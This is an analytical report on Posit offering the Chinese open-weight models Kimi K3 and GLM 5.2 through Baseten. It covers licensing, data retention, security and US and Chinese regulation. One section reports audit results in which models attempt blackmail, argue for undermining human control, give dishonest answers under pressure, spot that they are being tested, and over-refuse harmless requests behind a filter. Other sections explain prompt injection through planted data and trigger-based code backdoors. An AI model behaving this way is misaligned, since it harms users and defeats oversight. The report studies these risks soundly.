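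The rule is harder to apply to a university that gives researchers elsewhere direct access to its copy. Such access fits the description of Model as a Service, so a free academic service would be exempt only if it did not count as a "business", a term Moonshot doesn't define.

A host with $5 million in revenue can sell access to Kimi K3 without asking permission, unless it belongs to a group whose combined revenue is over the $20 million limit. If its own revenue passes that limit, it has to sign an agreement to keep selling access.

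In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, where it publishes the weights, one user called this freedom worthless, arguing that no company below the limit could run the model because the hardware costs, by the user's estimate, about $1 million. That is too strong, since a company with $15 million in revenue could buy or rent such hardware. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for efficient service, and a host with only eight would find it hard to match larger hosts' prices. Another user noted that the limit applies to revenue, not profit. Computing costs hosts so much that one can pass $20 million in revenue while earning very little.

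Baseten needs an agreement or certification. Sacra's *Baseten* estimates the company's annualized revenue at $600 million in March 2026, thirty times the limit. Baseten thanked Moonshot for access to the weights before their public release, so the two companies were already working together. Baseten's launch post does not mention a licence agreement or payments to Moonshot.

Other hosts have been more open about their ties to Moonshot. Together AI (2026) announced a partnership that covers Kimi K3 and all of Moonshot's later open-weight models. It told customers who adapt Kimi models that they could leave out the attribution the licence normally requires, which is consistent with the exemption for certified partners. Modal also partnered with Moonshot for the K3 release.

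Posit, as Baseten's customer, almost certainly does not need its own agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's licence is for people who obtain a copy of the model, and Posit receives only the text that Baseten's copy produces. Even if the licence did bind Posit, an agreement would probably be unnecessary because subscribers use Kimi K3 inside Posit Assistant, which is a harness in an end-user product. Posit could also argue that it only relays requests, but this is less certain because Posit Assistant adds its own instructions and context. If Baseten is a certified partner, neither rule applies to Posit.

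If Posit ran Kimi K3 itself, as it did with Gemma 4, it could no longer claim to relay requests to someone else's model, but the exception for harnesses would probably still cover it. The branding rule is unlikely to affect Posit soon, because Posit AI would need a million subscribers at $20 a month to reach $20 million in monthly revenue. Posit also already shows the name "Kimi K3" in its menu.

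The biggest gap in the licence is that Moonshot does not explain how a host becomes a "certified inference partner", or whether certification is the same as a separate agreement. A host's customers therefore can't tell from the licence alone which exemption they are relying on.

### What open weights give a buyer

Open weights let buyers choose between hosts. Vercel, for example, sends a request for Kimi K3 to another host if the first one fails. Posit could leave Baseten for a competitor and keep the same two models.

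However, the service would not be identical. Baseten attributes most quality problems at hosts to frontend errors, such as misreading a model's tool calls, and only a minority to compressed weights. Moonshot therefore provides a test, Kimi Vendor Verifier, that hosts can use to check their versions of its models. Baseten repeated the test as it made the model faster, to check that it had not introduced new errors.

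Competition has had less effect on prices. Different hosts charge nearly the same for Kimi K3. The user who criticized the licence blamed it for this, since every large host needs Moonshot's permission. But GLM 5.2's hosts needed no permission, and they also charged almost the same as each other the day after its release. Similar hardware costs, or hosts copying the maker's price list, could explain both cases.

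A host that finds a cheaper way to run GLM 5.2 can cut its price as far as it likes. Baseten already charged about half as much as Z.ai for cached text in August, judging by Posit's price list. Moonshot, however, can refuse large hosts an agreement to run Kimi K3, or ask for a share of their revenue, which would limit how far they could cut prices. Interconnected, a newsletter separate from Lambert's Interconnects, describes revenue sharing as likely. Nobody has published the terms, so the effect on Posit's price is unknown.

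Buyers can also choose where a model runs. The Swedish host Berget AI runs Kimi K3 on servers in Sweden, according to *Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash are now generally available* (Olsson, 2026). Berget charges €3 for input and €15 for output, the same numbers as Moonshot's dollar prices. According to Baseten's *Regional deployments*, customers can rent chips for their exclusive use and restrict them to the United States or the European Union. If they don't choose a region, Baseten may place the model anywhere in the world.

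The third benefit is permanent access, but only for those who have the weights and can run them. A host can drop a model at any time. Berget AI introduced GLM 5.2 in June and withdrew it in September to make room for newer models, and by December Posit no longer listed it either. Customers who needed GLM 5.2 could still go to another host or download the weights. They would have neither option if the maker of a proprietary model withdrew it.

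Kimi K3's position is less secure. Its licence has no expiry date and no clause allowing Moonshot to revoke it, but a large host also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could have both. If Baseten lost its agreement, Posit would have to find another approved host or run the model itself. Interconnected also points out that such contracts would make it easier for the US government to restrict the model.

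### How few can run Kimi K3

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. Baseten needs eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to hold one copy and leave room for the computation. Moonshot AI's page on Dell's model site lists one compatible Dell server, the XE9780 with Nvidia B300 chips. A hospital or bank could therefore run Kimi K3 in its own building, but not on equipment bought for ordinary data analysis.

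GLM 5.2 takes up nearly as much space in its original 16-bit form, because its 753 billion parameters need two bytes each. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) lists an 8-bit version from Z.ai, which would take up about half as much space but is still far too large for a laptop.

Renting is easier, but not every cloud service supports every model. According to the same guide, in August 2026 customers could run either model on one large machine rented from Amazon, but they had to set up the software themselves. Amazon's ready-made catalog still offered the older Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5, and its service for importing customers' own models did not support the designs of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. An analyst whose company allowed only Amazon's ready-made services could not use either model, although the weights were public.

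### Why Chinese laboratories release weights

Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing the weights solves a capacity problem. US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants to use its models. When it publishes the weights, companies elsewhere can run the models on chips they already own. Moonshot can then reach far more people while still selling its own subscriptions and access.

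Events in July fit this account well. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers, and early measurements collected by Latent Space showed Moonshot's service running at only 26 to 28 tokens per second. Chan expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once the weights were released, and Databricks did.

Moonshot gains users in the way he describes, but the hosts collect the money those users pay, which is a serious drawback for a company that has to pay for training. The new licence looks like Moonshot's response, because it lets the company claim part of the hosts' revenue without supplying the chips.

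Interconnected gives more weight to publicity. Moonshot was founded in 2023, after the export controls began, and did not release the weights of its first model, Kimi 1. The model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Programmers in the United States gradually discovered that these were good and cheap for coding, and their use brought Moonshot feedback and attention from investors. Since Moonshot kept Kimi 1 closed despite the controls, a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. Chan also says the restrictions only make open weights more attractive.

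Some customers would refuse to send sensitive data to a Chinese company, however much computing capacity it had. Moonshot can reach them only through outside hosts or by letting them run the model themselves. It would still have this reason to let others host its models if the United States lifted its export controls.

Politics may also play a part. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Official approval probably makes it easier for laboratories to release their weights, but it does not oblige them to release everything. Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. This is consistent with Chan's argument, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and so needs other companies' chips less.

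American companies have released weights without facing any export controls. Meta helped popularize the practice with its Llama models in 2023. OpenAI and Google now publish some models but keep their most capable ones private. Companies seem most willing to publish their best models when they are trying to catch up, and least willing when they can easily sell access. In July 2026, Moonshot was trying to catch up. It had a strong model, but less money than the American leaders and too few chips to serve its customers.

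Z.ai's reasons are less clear, because most of this evidence concerns Moonshot. Under the MIT licence, Z.ai can't claim any of Baseten's revenue from GLM 5.2. Z.ai published the weights three days after giving subscribers access, so it had very little time to profit from being the only seller. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3.

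## Data, security and legal risks of a Chinese model on a Western server

The case for using Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2 through an American host depends on four claims: the model's Chinese developer never sees the user's prompts, the host does not keep them, the model behaves acceptably, and its use will stay legal. American hosting almost completely ensures the first, and Posit's contracts mostly ensure the second. Neither hosting nor the contracts do much to change the model's behavior, which comes with the weights, or to keep governments from restricting its use.

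### Where the prompts go

Weights are files of numbers and cannot send data by themselves. Baseten's software receives the prompts and returns the answers, so Moonshot AI and Z.ai would see a subscriber's prompts only if Baseten passed them on.

The code the model writes is a weaker point. Posit Assistant runs it in the subscriber's own R or Python session, where it can read files and use the internet connection. In *Privacy and AI Assistants*, Couch and Altman (2025) conceded that a model with this ability can do essentially anything on the user's computer. They considered the risk acceptable because users can review code before approving it, and because the leading models of the time rarely ran anything dangerous. Approval protects the user whichever model is running, but the confidence in the models' caution dates from 2025, when Posit usually recommended Claude Sonnet, and Posit has to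 re-establish it for each new model.

Couch and Altman gave the example of an analyst working on a clinical trial whose agent runs code that returns confidential patient records. Those records then go to the company that runs the model. They advised against trying to hide such data from the model, because an agent that can run code can usually read the files anyway, and it is little help with the analysis if it can't. They recommended choosing a provider whose contract the user trusts.

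### What each company may keep

Under Posit's zero data retention agreements, providers promise to process each request in memory and to discard the prompt, any attached file contents and the answer once they have responded. Posit offers no model without such an agreement. It has one with Baseten for the open-weight models and one with Anthropic for Claude, so Kimi K3 gets the same contractual protection as Claude.

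Both promises have exceptions for legal requirements and for fighting misuse. A court could presumably order a provider to preserve prompts. The misuse exception is harder to predict, because automated misuse detection also flags legitimate work. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that OpenAI revoked the auditor's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after receiving material from a standard biology benchmark. An epidemiologist who analyzes pathogen data could have the same problem with an American or a Chinese model.

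The prompt cache slightly complicates Posit's statement that providers discard everything, because it temporarily keeps the results of processing a conversation after the answer is sent. These results are intermediate numbers, but they are derived from the user's text. Posit does not explain how the cache fits with its statement.

Zero data retention also doesn't bind Posit itself. When people create an account, Posit asks whether it may collect their data to train models and improve the service. The answer makes more difference to how long a conversation survives than the choice between Kimi K3 and Claude:

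| Who holds the data | What it may keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten or Anthropic, through Posit AI | Nothing, apart from the exceptions | Until it has responded |
| Anthropic, through a customer's ordinary developer account | Prompts and answers | About 30 days by default |
| Posit, if the user opted in | Usage traces, including conversations | Up to 5 years |
| Posit, if the user opted out | Basic operational data without prompts or answers | 30 days |

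The figure for ordinary Anthropic accounts is from November 2025. Someone who opted out and uses Kimi K3 through Posit AI should leave fewer traces than someone who connects a standard Claude account. Opting in allows an American company to keep the conversation for years. Users can change this in the settings, but Posit doesn't say whether opting out later deletes what it has already collected.

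These promises may not be enough for a hospital. US health privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a separate contract, called a business associate agreement, with a vendor that handles its patient records. Couch and Altman wrote that Anthropic can provide one. Posit's FAQ mentions no such agreement for Posit AI, so a hospital would have to ask whether Posit offers one before sending patient data to any model in the service, including Claude. It would also have to ask where Baseten's servers are.

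### How the models behave

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot AI released the weights, but only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found it more capable than GLM 5.2 but well below the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

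For that last result, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. They did not test whether the public versions of Claude and GPT would have refused, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 is less restrained. The result matters to governments, which have to consider everyone who might download the weights, but it has little bearing on someone who wants help with a regression.

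Agarwal's audit, a one-person project dated the same day as Posit's announcement, comes closer to what a user might notice. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 in two setups. On Moonshot's own service, the model reasoned before answering and Moonshot's content filter was active. On Together AI's servers, Agarwal used the official weights with no outside filter and with reasoning switched off. Three other models took some of the same tests:

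| Test | Kimi K3 on Moonshot | Kimi K3 on Together AI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario, share of 100 runs | 4% | 22–26% | 0% | 13% | 98% |
| Honesty under pressure, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Kimi K3 behaved much worse on Together AI, the American host, than on Moonshot. It also tried to argue for undermining human control far more often, in 95% of cases compared with 7%.

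Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, so the audit can't show how much each contributed. Posit's setup differs from both of those tested. It uses an outside host, Baseten, which is like Together AI in that respect, but Kimi K3 presumably reasons before it answers Posit's subscribers, as it did on Moonshot's service. Still, a good safety score on Moonshot's service is weak evidence about the same model elsewhere, because a customer who moves to another host loses Moonshot's filter.

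Losing the filter has advantages, too. On Moonshot's service, 70% of harmless requests in one test ended in a refusal, mostly because the filter returned an empty answer. On Together AI the model refused only 4% of them, while still refusing 86.5% of unsafe ones. (An appendix to the audit gives different figures for this test, so they are only a rough guide.)

Kimi K3 was about as hard to trick into harmful answers as GPT-4o. On a fixed set of prompts designed for this, where a lower score is safer, Kimi K3 scored 0.048, GPT-4o 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. The audit's results didn't divide clearly between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro resorted to blackmail in nearly every run, but Kimi K3 on Together AI was closer to GPT-4o than to DeepSeek on both tests in the table.

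Kimi K3 often identified the scenario as a test in its output, sometimes naming the exact experiment. Recognizing a test might make a model behave better than usual, but it did not always prevent bad behavior. In the blackmail scenario on Together AI, the model mentioned the test in 91 of 100 runs and attempted blackmail in at least 22, so at least 13 runs included both.

For data analysis, Agarwal's results on leaking confidential information matter more than the blackmail scenario. Kimi K3 leaked nothing in 100 runs on Together AI, and in most of them it did not mention a test. That is reassuring, but each run was a single exchange in which the model had no tools, and an agent with access to real files and a network connection has more ways to fail.

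The other test measures honesty, meaning whether a model stays truthful when the prompt gives it a reason not to. An analyst who asks for a summary showing that a campaign worked gives the model a mild reason of this kind. Kimi K3's low score on Together AI suggests that reasoning, Moonshot's filter or both help it give truthful answers in such cases. GPT-4o scored hardly any better, so phrasing the question neutrally is sensible with any model.

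### Instructions hidden in data

Neither set of tests covers prompt injection, a risk specific to agents. Suppose a survey has a column of free-text comments, and one respondent has written an instruction to upload the whole file to a web address. A person would recognize this as an odd comment, but a model processes the user's request and the file's contents as one stream of text and might follow the instruction.

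In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The result doesn't directly measure the safety of Moonshot's or Z.ai's models, and the DeepSeek models tested were older than the one Posit offers now. But it shows that models can differ greatly in this respect, so two agents with similar coding scores may not be equally safe to use on files from strangers. The best defense is to read the code before approving it and look for steps the task doesn't need, such as contacting a website in code that should only make a plot.

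### Censorship and insecure code

Chinese law requires a model's training data and outputs to align with "Core Socialist Values", according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In the tests it describes, the strongest refusals were on topics connected with Taiwanese independence and Hong Kong's democracy movement.

A Western host can leave out a filter that the maker runs on its own servers, but hosting the model elsewhere doesn't change what it learned in training. Further training might, and anyone with the weights can attempt that within the licence. Posit AI subscribers get the model as Baseten runs it.

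Most data analysis never touches these subjects, but they matter to a political scientist who studies Taiwanese elections, or to a newsroom that has a model sort thousands of articles about Hong Kong by tone. Slanted labels are harder to notice than a refusal, because the output looks like an ordinary column of data. The user could have Claude label a random sample of the same articles and read those where the two models disagree. Claude may have its own biases, so agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

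There is less evidence about the security of the code these models write. Enterprise DNA describes a June 2026 study by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, *What's In America's Code?*, which ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models. One was Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and none came from Z.ai, so the study is weak evidence about Kimi K3 and doesn't cover GLM 5.2.

The risk from insecure code depends on how the code is used. Posit's users build web applications in R, and one that puts visitors' text straight into a database query gives an attacker far more openings than a script that an analyst runs once on a local file. Users can't expect Posit to catch the mistake, because its *Privacy & terms* rules out support for any code written in Positron, with or without AI, whichever company's model produced it.

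A deliberate backdoor would be worse than an ordinary mistake. A developer could in principle train a model to write subtly unsafe code only when it sees a particular trigger, such as a certain organization's name. Senator Tom Cotton raised this possibility in a letter to the US commerce secretary, quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He wrote that backdoors "may be embedded" and argued that auditing the weights provides only limited assurance, but the quoted passage gives no example of a backdoor.

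### What open weights let outsiders check

Defenders of open-weight models answer that publishing the weights makes the models safer in some ways. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper concerned mainly with the dangers, summarizes their argument that wider access lets more researchers audit a model and find its weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers can work on one fixed version, so others can repeat a test exactly. The maker of a proprietary model can change it between tests.

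Agarwal's audit illustrates both points. Because Together AI could host Kimi K3, Agarwal could test it without Moonshot's filter and see how much the results changed. Agarwal could not do this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions in a biology test, leaving Sonnet with a score of 26.4%. It scored 65.1% on the questions that got through, but how it would have done on the others is unknown.

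Even with access to the weights, nobody can read through 2.8 trillion numbers and find a backdoor the way a programmer might find one in source code. Testers have to try inputs and watch what happens, and they will miss a trigger they never think to try. Cotton is right about that limit, but it also applies to proprietary models, which outsiders have even fewer ways to examine. Open weights make a hidden flaw easier to look for, but they don't give anyone confidence that it isn't there. Buyers still have to choose partly on how much they trust Moonshot or Anthropic.

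The harm from publishing a model's weights falls mostly on people other than Posit subscribers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that flaws can spread quickly and that malicious users can easily bypass a published model's safeguards, though it also sees clear benefits and favors a mix of open-weight and proprietary models. A subscriber who plots rainfall isn't directly harmed when a criminal misuses the same weights, but that misuse could give governments a reason to restrict the models.

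### The House chairmen's case

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. They reject the idea that Western hosting is enough to remove the risk (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they counted Airbnb's use of Chinese models as an example of the risk although the models run on American infrastructure.

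The chairmen mainly compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody remembers where it came from. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads security flaws even if Beijing does nothing.

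The comparison with Huawei fits Posit poorly. Posit names each model and its maker in its documentation, and subscribers can change models from a menu. R code that Kimi K3 has already written will still run if the model disappears. The chairmen's worry is more realistic for a company that has trained its own product on top of a Chinese model, since replacing the model could take months of work. Posit depends on Chinese laboratories for new open-weight models of this quality, but not for its service as a whole.

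The chairmen also object to how the models were made, which running Kimi K3 in an American data center does not change. Their objection rests partly on NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory that names both Moonshot and Z.ai. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and is common and often legitimate. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including Claude, on a huge scale and against their terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. If the accusation is correct, Posit is selling Claude alongside models that may owe some of their ability to distilling models like Claude.

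Z.ai attracts further suspicion because the US Commerce Department has put the company, under its older name Zhipu, on the Entity List. The list restricts exports to the company but does not by itself forbid Americans to use its models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed, so the visits raise questions about Z.ai but don't show that anyone tampered with GLM.

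The chairmen also warned that Zhipu's newest open-weight model had become very good at cyberattacks, and that removing such a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. This supports their case for testing and monitoring Chinese models, but it is a weaker argument for keeping an analyst from using one, because attackers would still have the weights.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The one that would affect Posit's customers most would ban Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Posit could easily supply such a list. None of these recommendations has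 legal force by itself.

### What US rules covered by December

The clearest federal restriction in force concerned DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, although the government did not publish a notice until 20 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

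Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 aren't DeepSeek products, so the order doesn't cover them. But it covers third-party products developed using "DeepSeek implementations", and Posit now offers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An analyst at a civilian agency can't use that model for work. It is less clear whether the agency could keep a Posit AI subscription and use only the other models, so it should ask its lawyers or request an exception first.

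Help Net Security reports that the Department of War and some agencies go further, barring Chinese models in general from government systems for both employees and contractors. That would rule out Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 on those systems, whoever hosts them.

States have their own rules, which may matter to Posit's users at public universities and health departments. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that banned DeepSeek on state-issued devices and state wireless networks, and that applied to contractors who used state equipment. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to extend such a ban to other Chinese models on state devices. This information dates from February 2025, so state employees would need to check the current rules.

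In Congress, Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. It was still a bill on 19 October, when it was mentioned in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), published by the Select Committee on the CCP. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a softer bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

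| Measure | Whom it binds | Would it stop use of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | No | In force |
| Rules of the Department of War and some agencies | Their employees and contractors | Yes, on government systems | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Yes | Bill, as of October |
| House chairmen's proposed bar | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Yes | Recommendation, November |

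For a private company with no government work, then, none of these measures made it illegal to use either model through Posit AI.

### China's draft export controls

China could also end access. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

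The exemption should protect the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which were public months before the draft. China could not practically take them back anyway, because companies abroad already have copies. Future models are less certain. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

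The draft would restrict deploying controlled models abroad, but it would not stop foreigners from using them through websites, apps or APIs. If China applied it strictly to a new Kimi or GLM, Baseten might be unable to run the model, while Moonshot or Z.ai could still sell access from its own servers. Western customers would then have to either send their prompts to the Chinese maker or do without the model. Posit could keep offering the older models, but they would fall further behind the new ones over time.

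### What a wider US ban would mean for Posit's customers

If the House chairmen succeeded, federal contractors would be the first affected. The DHS order rests on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. In September 2025, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies used the same law against the software company Acronis. According to Inside Government Contracts, contractors with new or modified contracts could then no longer supply Acronis products to the agencies covered.

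The law firm commentary on that case in National Law Review also advised contractors to check whether they sell or use the excluded product, and complained that the rules don't define "use". If the government issued a similar order against Moonshot, it is hard to say whether it would cover a contractor that used Kimi K3 only to write the R code behind one plot in a report to an agency, since the report itself would contain nothing from Moonshot. A cautious contractor would probably forbid this. Keeping a record of which model helped with which project would at least let the contractor answer the question later.

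Banks and hospitals would face a different uncertainty. The US government treats both sectors as critical infrastructure, but the chairmen proposed a ban only for sensitive functions. A hospital might have to stop using GLM in software that monitors patients but could still use it to chart parking revenue. Many would find it simpler to ban Chinese models everywhere than to decide which uses are allowed, and some companies may do so before any law requires it.

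Complying would be fairly easy within Posit AI, where customers could pick a Claude model from the same menu, although a regulated company might have to test its procedures again with the new model. Switching would not necessarily cost more, since by December Sonnet 5.5 used less credit than Kimi K3 for the same text, though more than GLM 5.3. Complying would be harder for customers who run the weights on their own servers, because they can't download Claude. They would need an American or European open-weight model, and by Raschka's measure the best American one was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

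## Why Western developers adopt Chinese models: Posit and the wider evidence

Companies adopt models to different degrees. The smallest step is to list a model in a menu, as Posit did in August. A company can also make a model the default, or build it into a product whose customers may never learn which model they are using. All three are commonly called adoption, although a company can easily drop a menu entry and may need months to replace a model inside a product.

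Posit has announced that it lists the two models, but it has not published how many subscribers use them. The closest evidence is from May, when, according to Couch, a large majority of the users who shared their data with Posit stayed with the default model, Claude Sonnet. They could choose only among Claude models, but one of these, Haiku, used credit at a third of Sonnet's rate. A lower price alone was apparently not enough to make most of them switch.

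The default was still a Claude model in December. Posit recommended Sonnet 5.5 for most data science work and advised anyone unsure to start with it. It listed the open-weight models under "More models", together with older versions of Claude, so subscribers had to look for them.

Listing a model also costs Posit little. Posit Assistant works the same way with every model, and if Posit pays Baseten by the token, as its price list suggests, a model nobody picks costs almost nothing to keep.

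### How Posit's list changed

Posit described its selection of models in May, August and December:

| 2026 | Claude models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 |
| 10 August | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | Gemma 4, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 |
| 1 December | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and five older models | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

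(The August row comes from a price table that may leave out older Claude models, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still available in December.)

In little more than six months, the open-weight part of the list went from one American model to five Chinese ones. In August, Posit (2026) had warned users of this turnover. GLM 5.2 stayed on the list for less than four months. Claude Opus 5 was also missing in December, although the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were still there.

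Posit did not explain why it dropped Gemma 4, its only American open-weight model. Cost is a likely reason. Posit ran Gemma 4 on GPUs rented by the hour, so it paid for them even when few people were using the model. Gemma 4 was also no longer clearly better at reading plots than the cheap Chinese models. Mendes (2026) reports in *LM Studio adds GLM-5.3-Flash to Bionic* that GLM 5.3 Flash accepts images, unlike GLM 5.2. Nothing Posit has published suggests that it preferred these models because they were Chinese.

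In December, Posit still described Kimi K3 as the most capable open-weight model in its service and suggested it for agentic coding. But the same page also listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer, performs better in independent tests and uses a third less credit.

### Which reasons Posit gave

The two House chairmen who investigated American companies' use of Chinese models listed the usual reasons for adopting them in a July letter to the food delivery company DoorDash: competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization and less reliance on a small number of proprietary providers (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Speed, control over where a model runs and the weakness of American open-weight models are also plausible reasons. Posit's statements support some of these reasons much better than others.

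Cost is the best-supported reason for adopting these models. It was the first advantage Posit mentioned in August, and the reason it added Gemma 4 in May. In the autumn, Posit published three newsletters on token costs within two weeks. In the last, it told users to start a new conversation when they change tasks, or to use a command that replaces a long conversation with a summary. These habits save money with any model, including Claude, so a subscriber who wants a smaller bill doesn't necessarily need a Chinese model.

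Posit also cited speed, although that advantage depends more on the host than on the model.

Quality seems to have decided when Posit acted. Cheap Chinese models were easy to buy from American companies well before August. Heroku (2026), a cloud platform for running applications, added Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1 and two GLM models on 18 February, two weeks before Posit launched its service with Claude alone. Posit wrote in August that earlier open-weight models had been just as close to the frontier on benchmarks, but that some newer ones were better rounded. If low prices and good scores had been enough, Posit could have added a Chinese model in March. (It may also have wanted to launch with a single supplier to keep things simple.)

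The model quality a user needs depends on the work. In May, Couch argued that exploring a dataset may not require the most capable model, partly because Posit Assistant takes only a few steps at a time then and the user can follow along. He recommended Gemma 4 or Haiku for importing, tidying and plotting data, and Sonnet or Opus for complex package development. By that reasoning, a subscriber with only simple tasks doesn't need Kimi K3.

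Control over hosting was closer to a condition for using Kimi K3 than a reason to prefer it. The model came with the same promises about data as Claude, and many customers could not have used it without them.

Posit does not give customization as a reason for adopting Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. It offers both models as their makers trained them and has announced no plan to train either on R code or statistical work. A company can therefore value open-weight models without using the freedom to customize them, which is what most distinguishes them from proprietary models.

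Posit had some reason to depend less on Anthropic. Altman and Couch (2026) reported in *2026-03-13 AI Newsletter* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The next day, Posit launched a service that ran entirely on Claude. By August it had a second source of capable models, but it announced them as cheaper and faster, and did not mention supply or say that it wanted to depend less on Anthropic.

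Posit only implied that American open-weight models were less capable, by calling Kimi K3 the most capable open-weight model available. It did not mention in the announcement that either Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2 was Chinese.

### Companies that build on Chinese models

The House chairmen's investigation covered three companies that went further than Posit, for partly different reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee says the inquiry drew on company documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings. The chairmen chose the companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is.

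#### Airbnb

Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and its customers use them without choosing them. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one of the models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

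In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favored Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", as reported in The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025).

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, explains in more detail why customizing a model is worth the effort. It describes a model that checks whether content breaks Airbnb's rules on pricing and payment. Airbnb calls the model thousands of times a minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds, because users are waiting to publish. Small open-weight models are fast enough, but without further training they often miss distinctions that matter to the company.

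The engineers therefore trained a small model on Airbnb's own examples. They used the probability it assigns to each possible answer as a score, and Airbnb can choose the score at which it blocks content. A higher cutoff blocks fewer legitimate listings but lets more violations through. On 10,000 examples held out of training, the small model matched the quality of the best proprietary models in under 100 milliseconds and at about 1% of their cost.

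This is a strong case for open weights, but probably not for Chinese ones. Gibson and Elmalaha call the model "E2B", for two billion effective parameters, a label Google uses for a small version of Gemma. If the model was Gemma, Airbnb got its speed, savings and control over errors from an American model. Companies with a narrow task can often use a small model, so it doesn't matter much to them which country has the best large one.

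Posit's Next Edit Suggestions are a narrow task of this kind. Posit Assistant's users, however, ask for many different things, and no single task is common enough to train a specialized model for.

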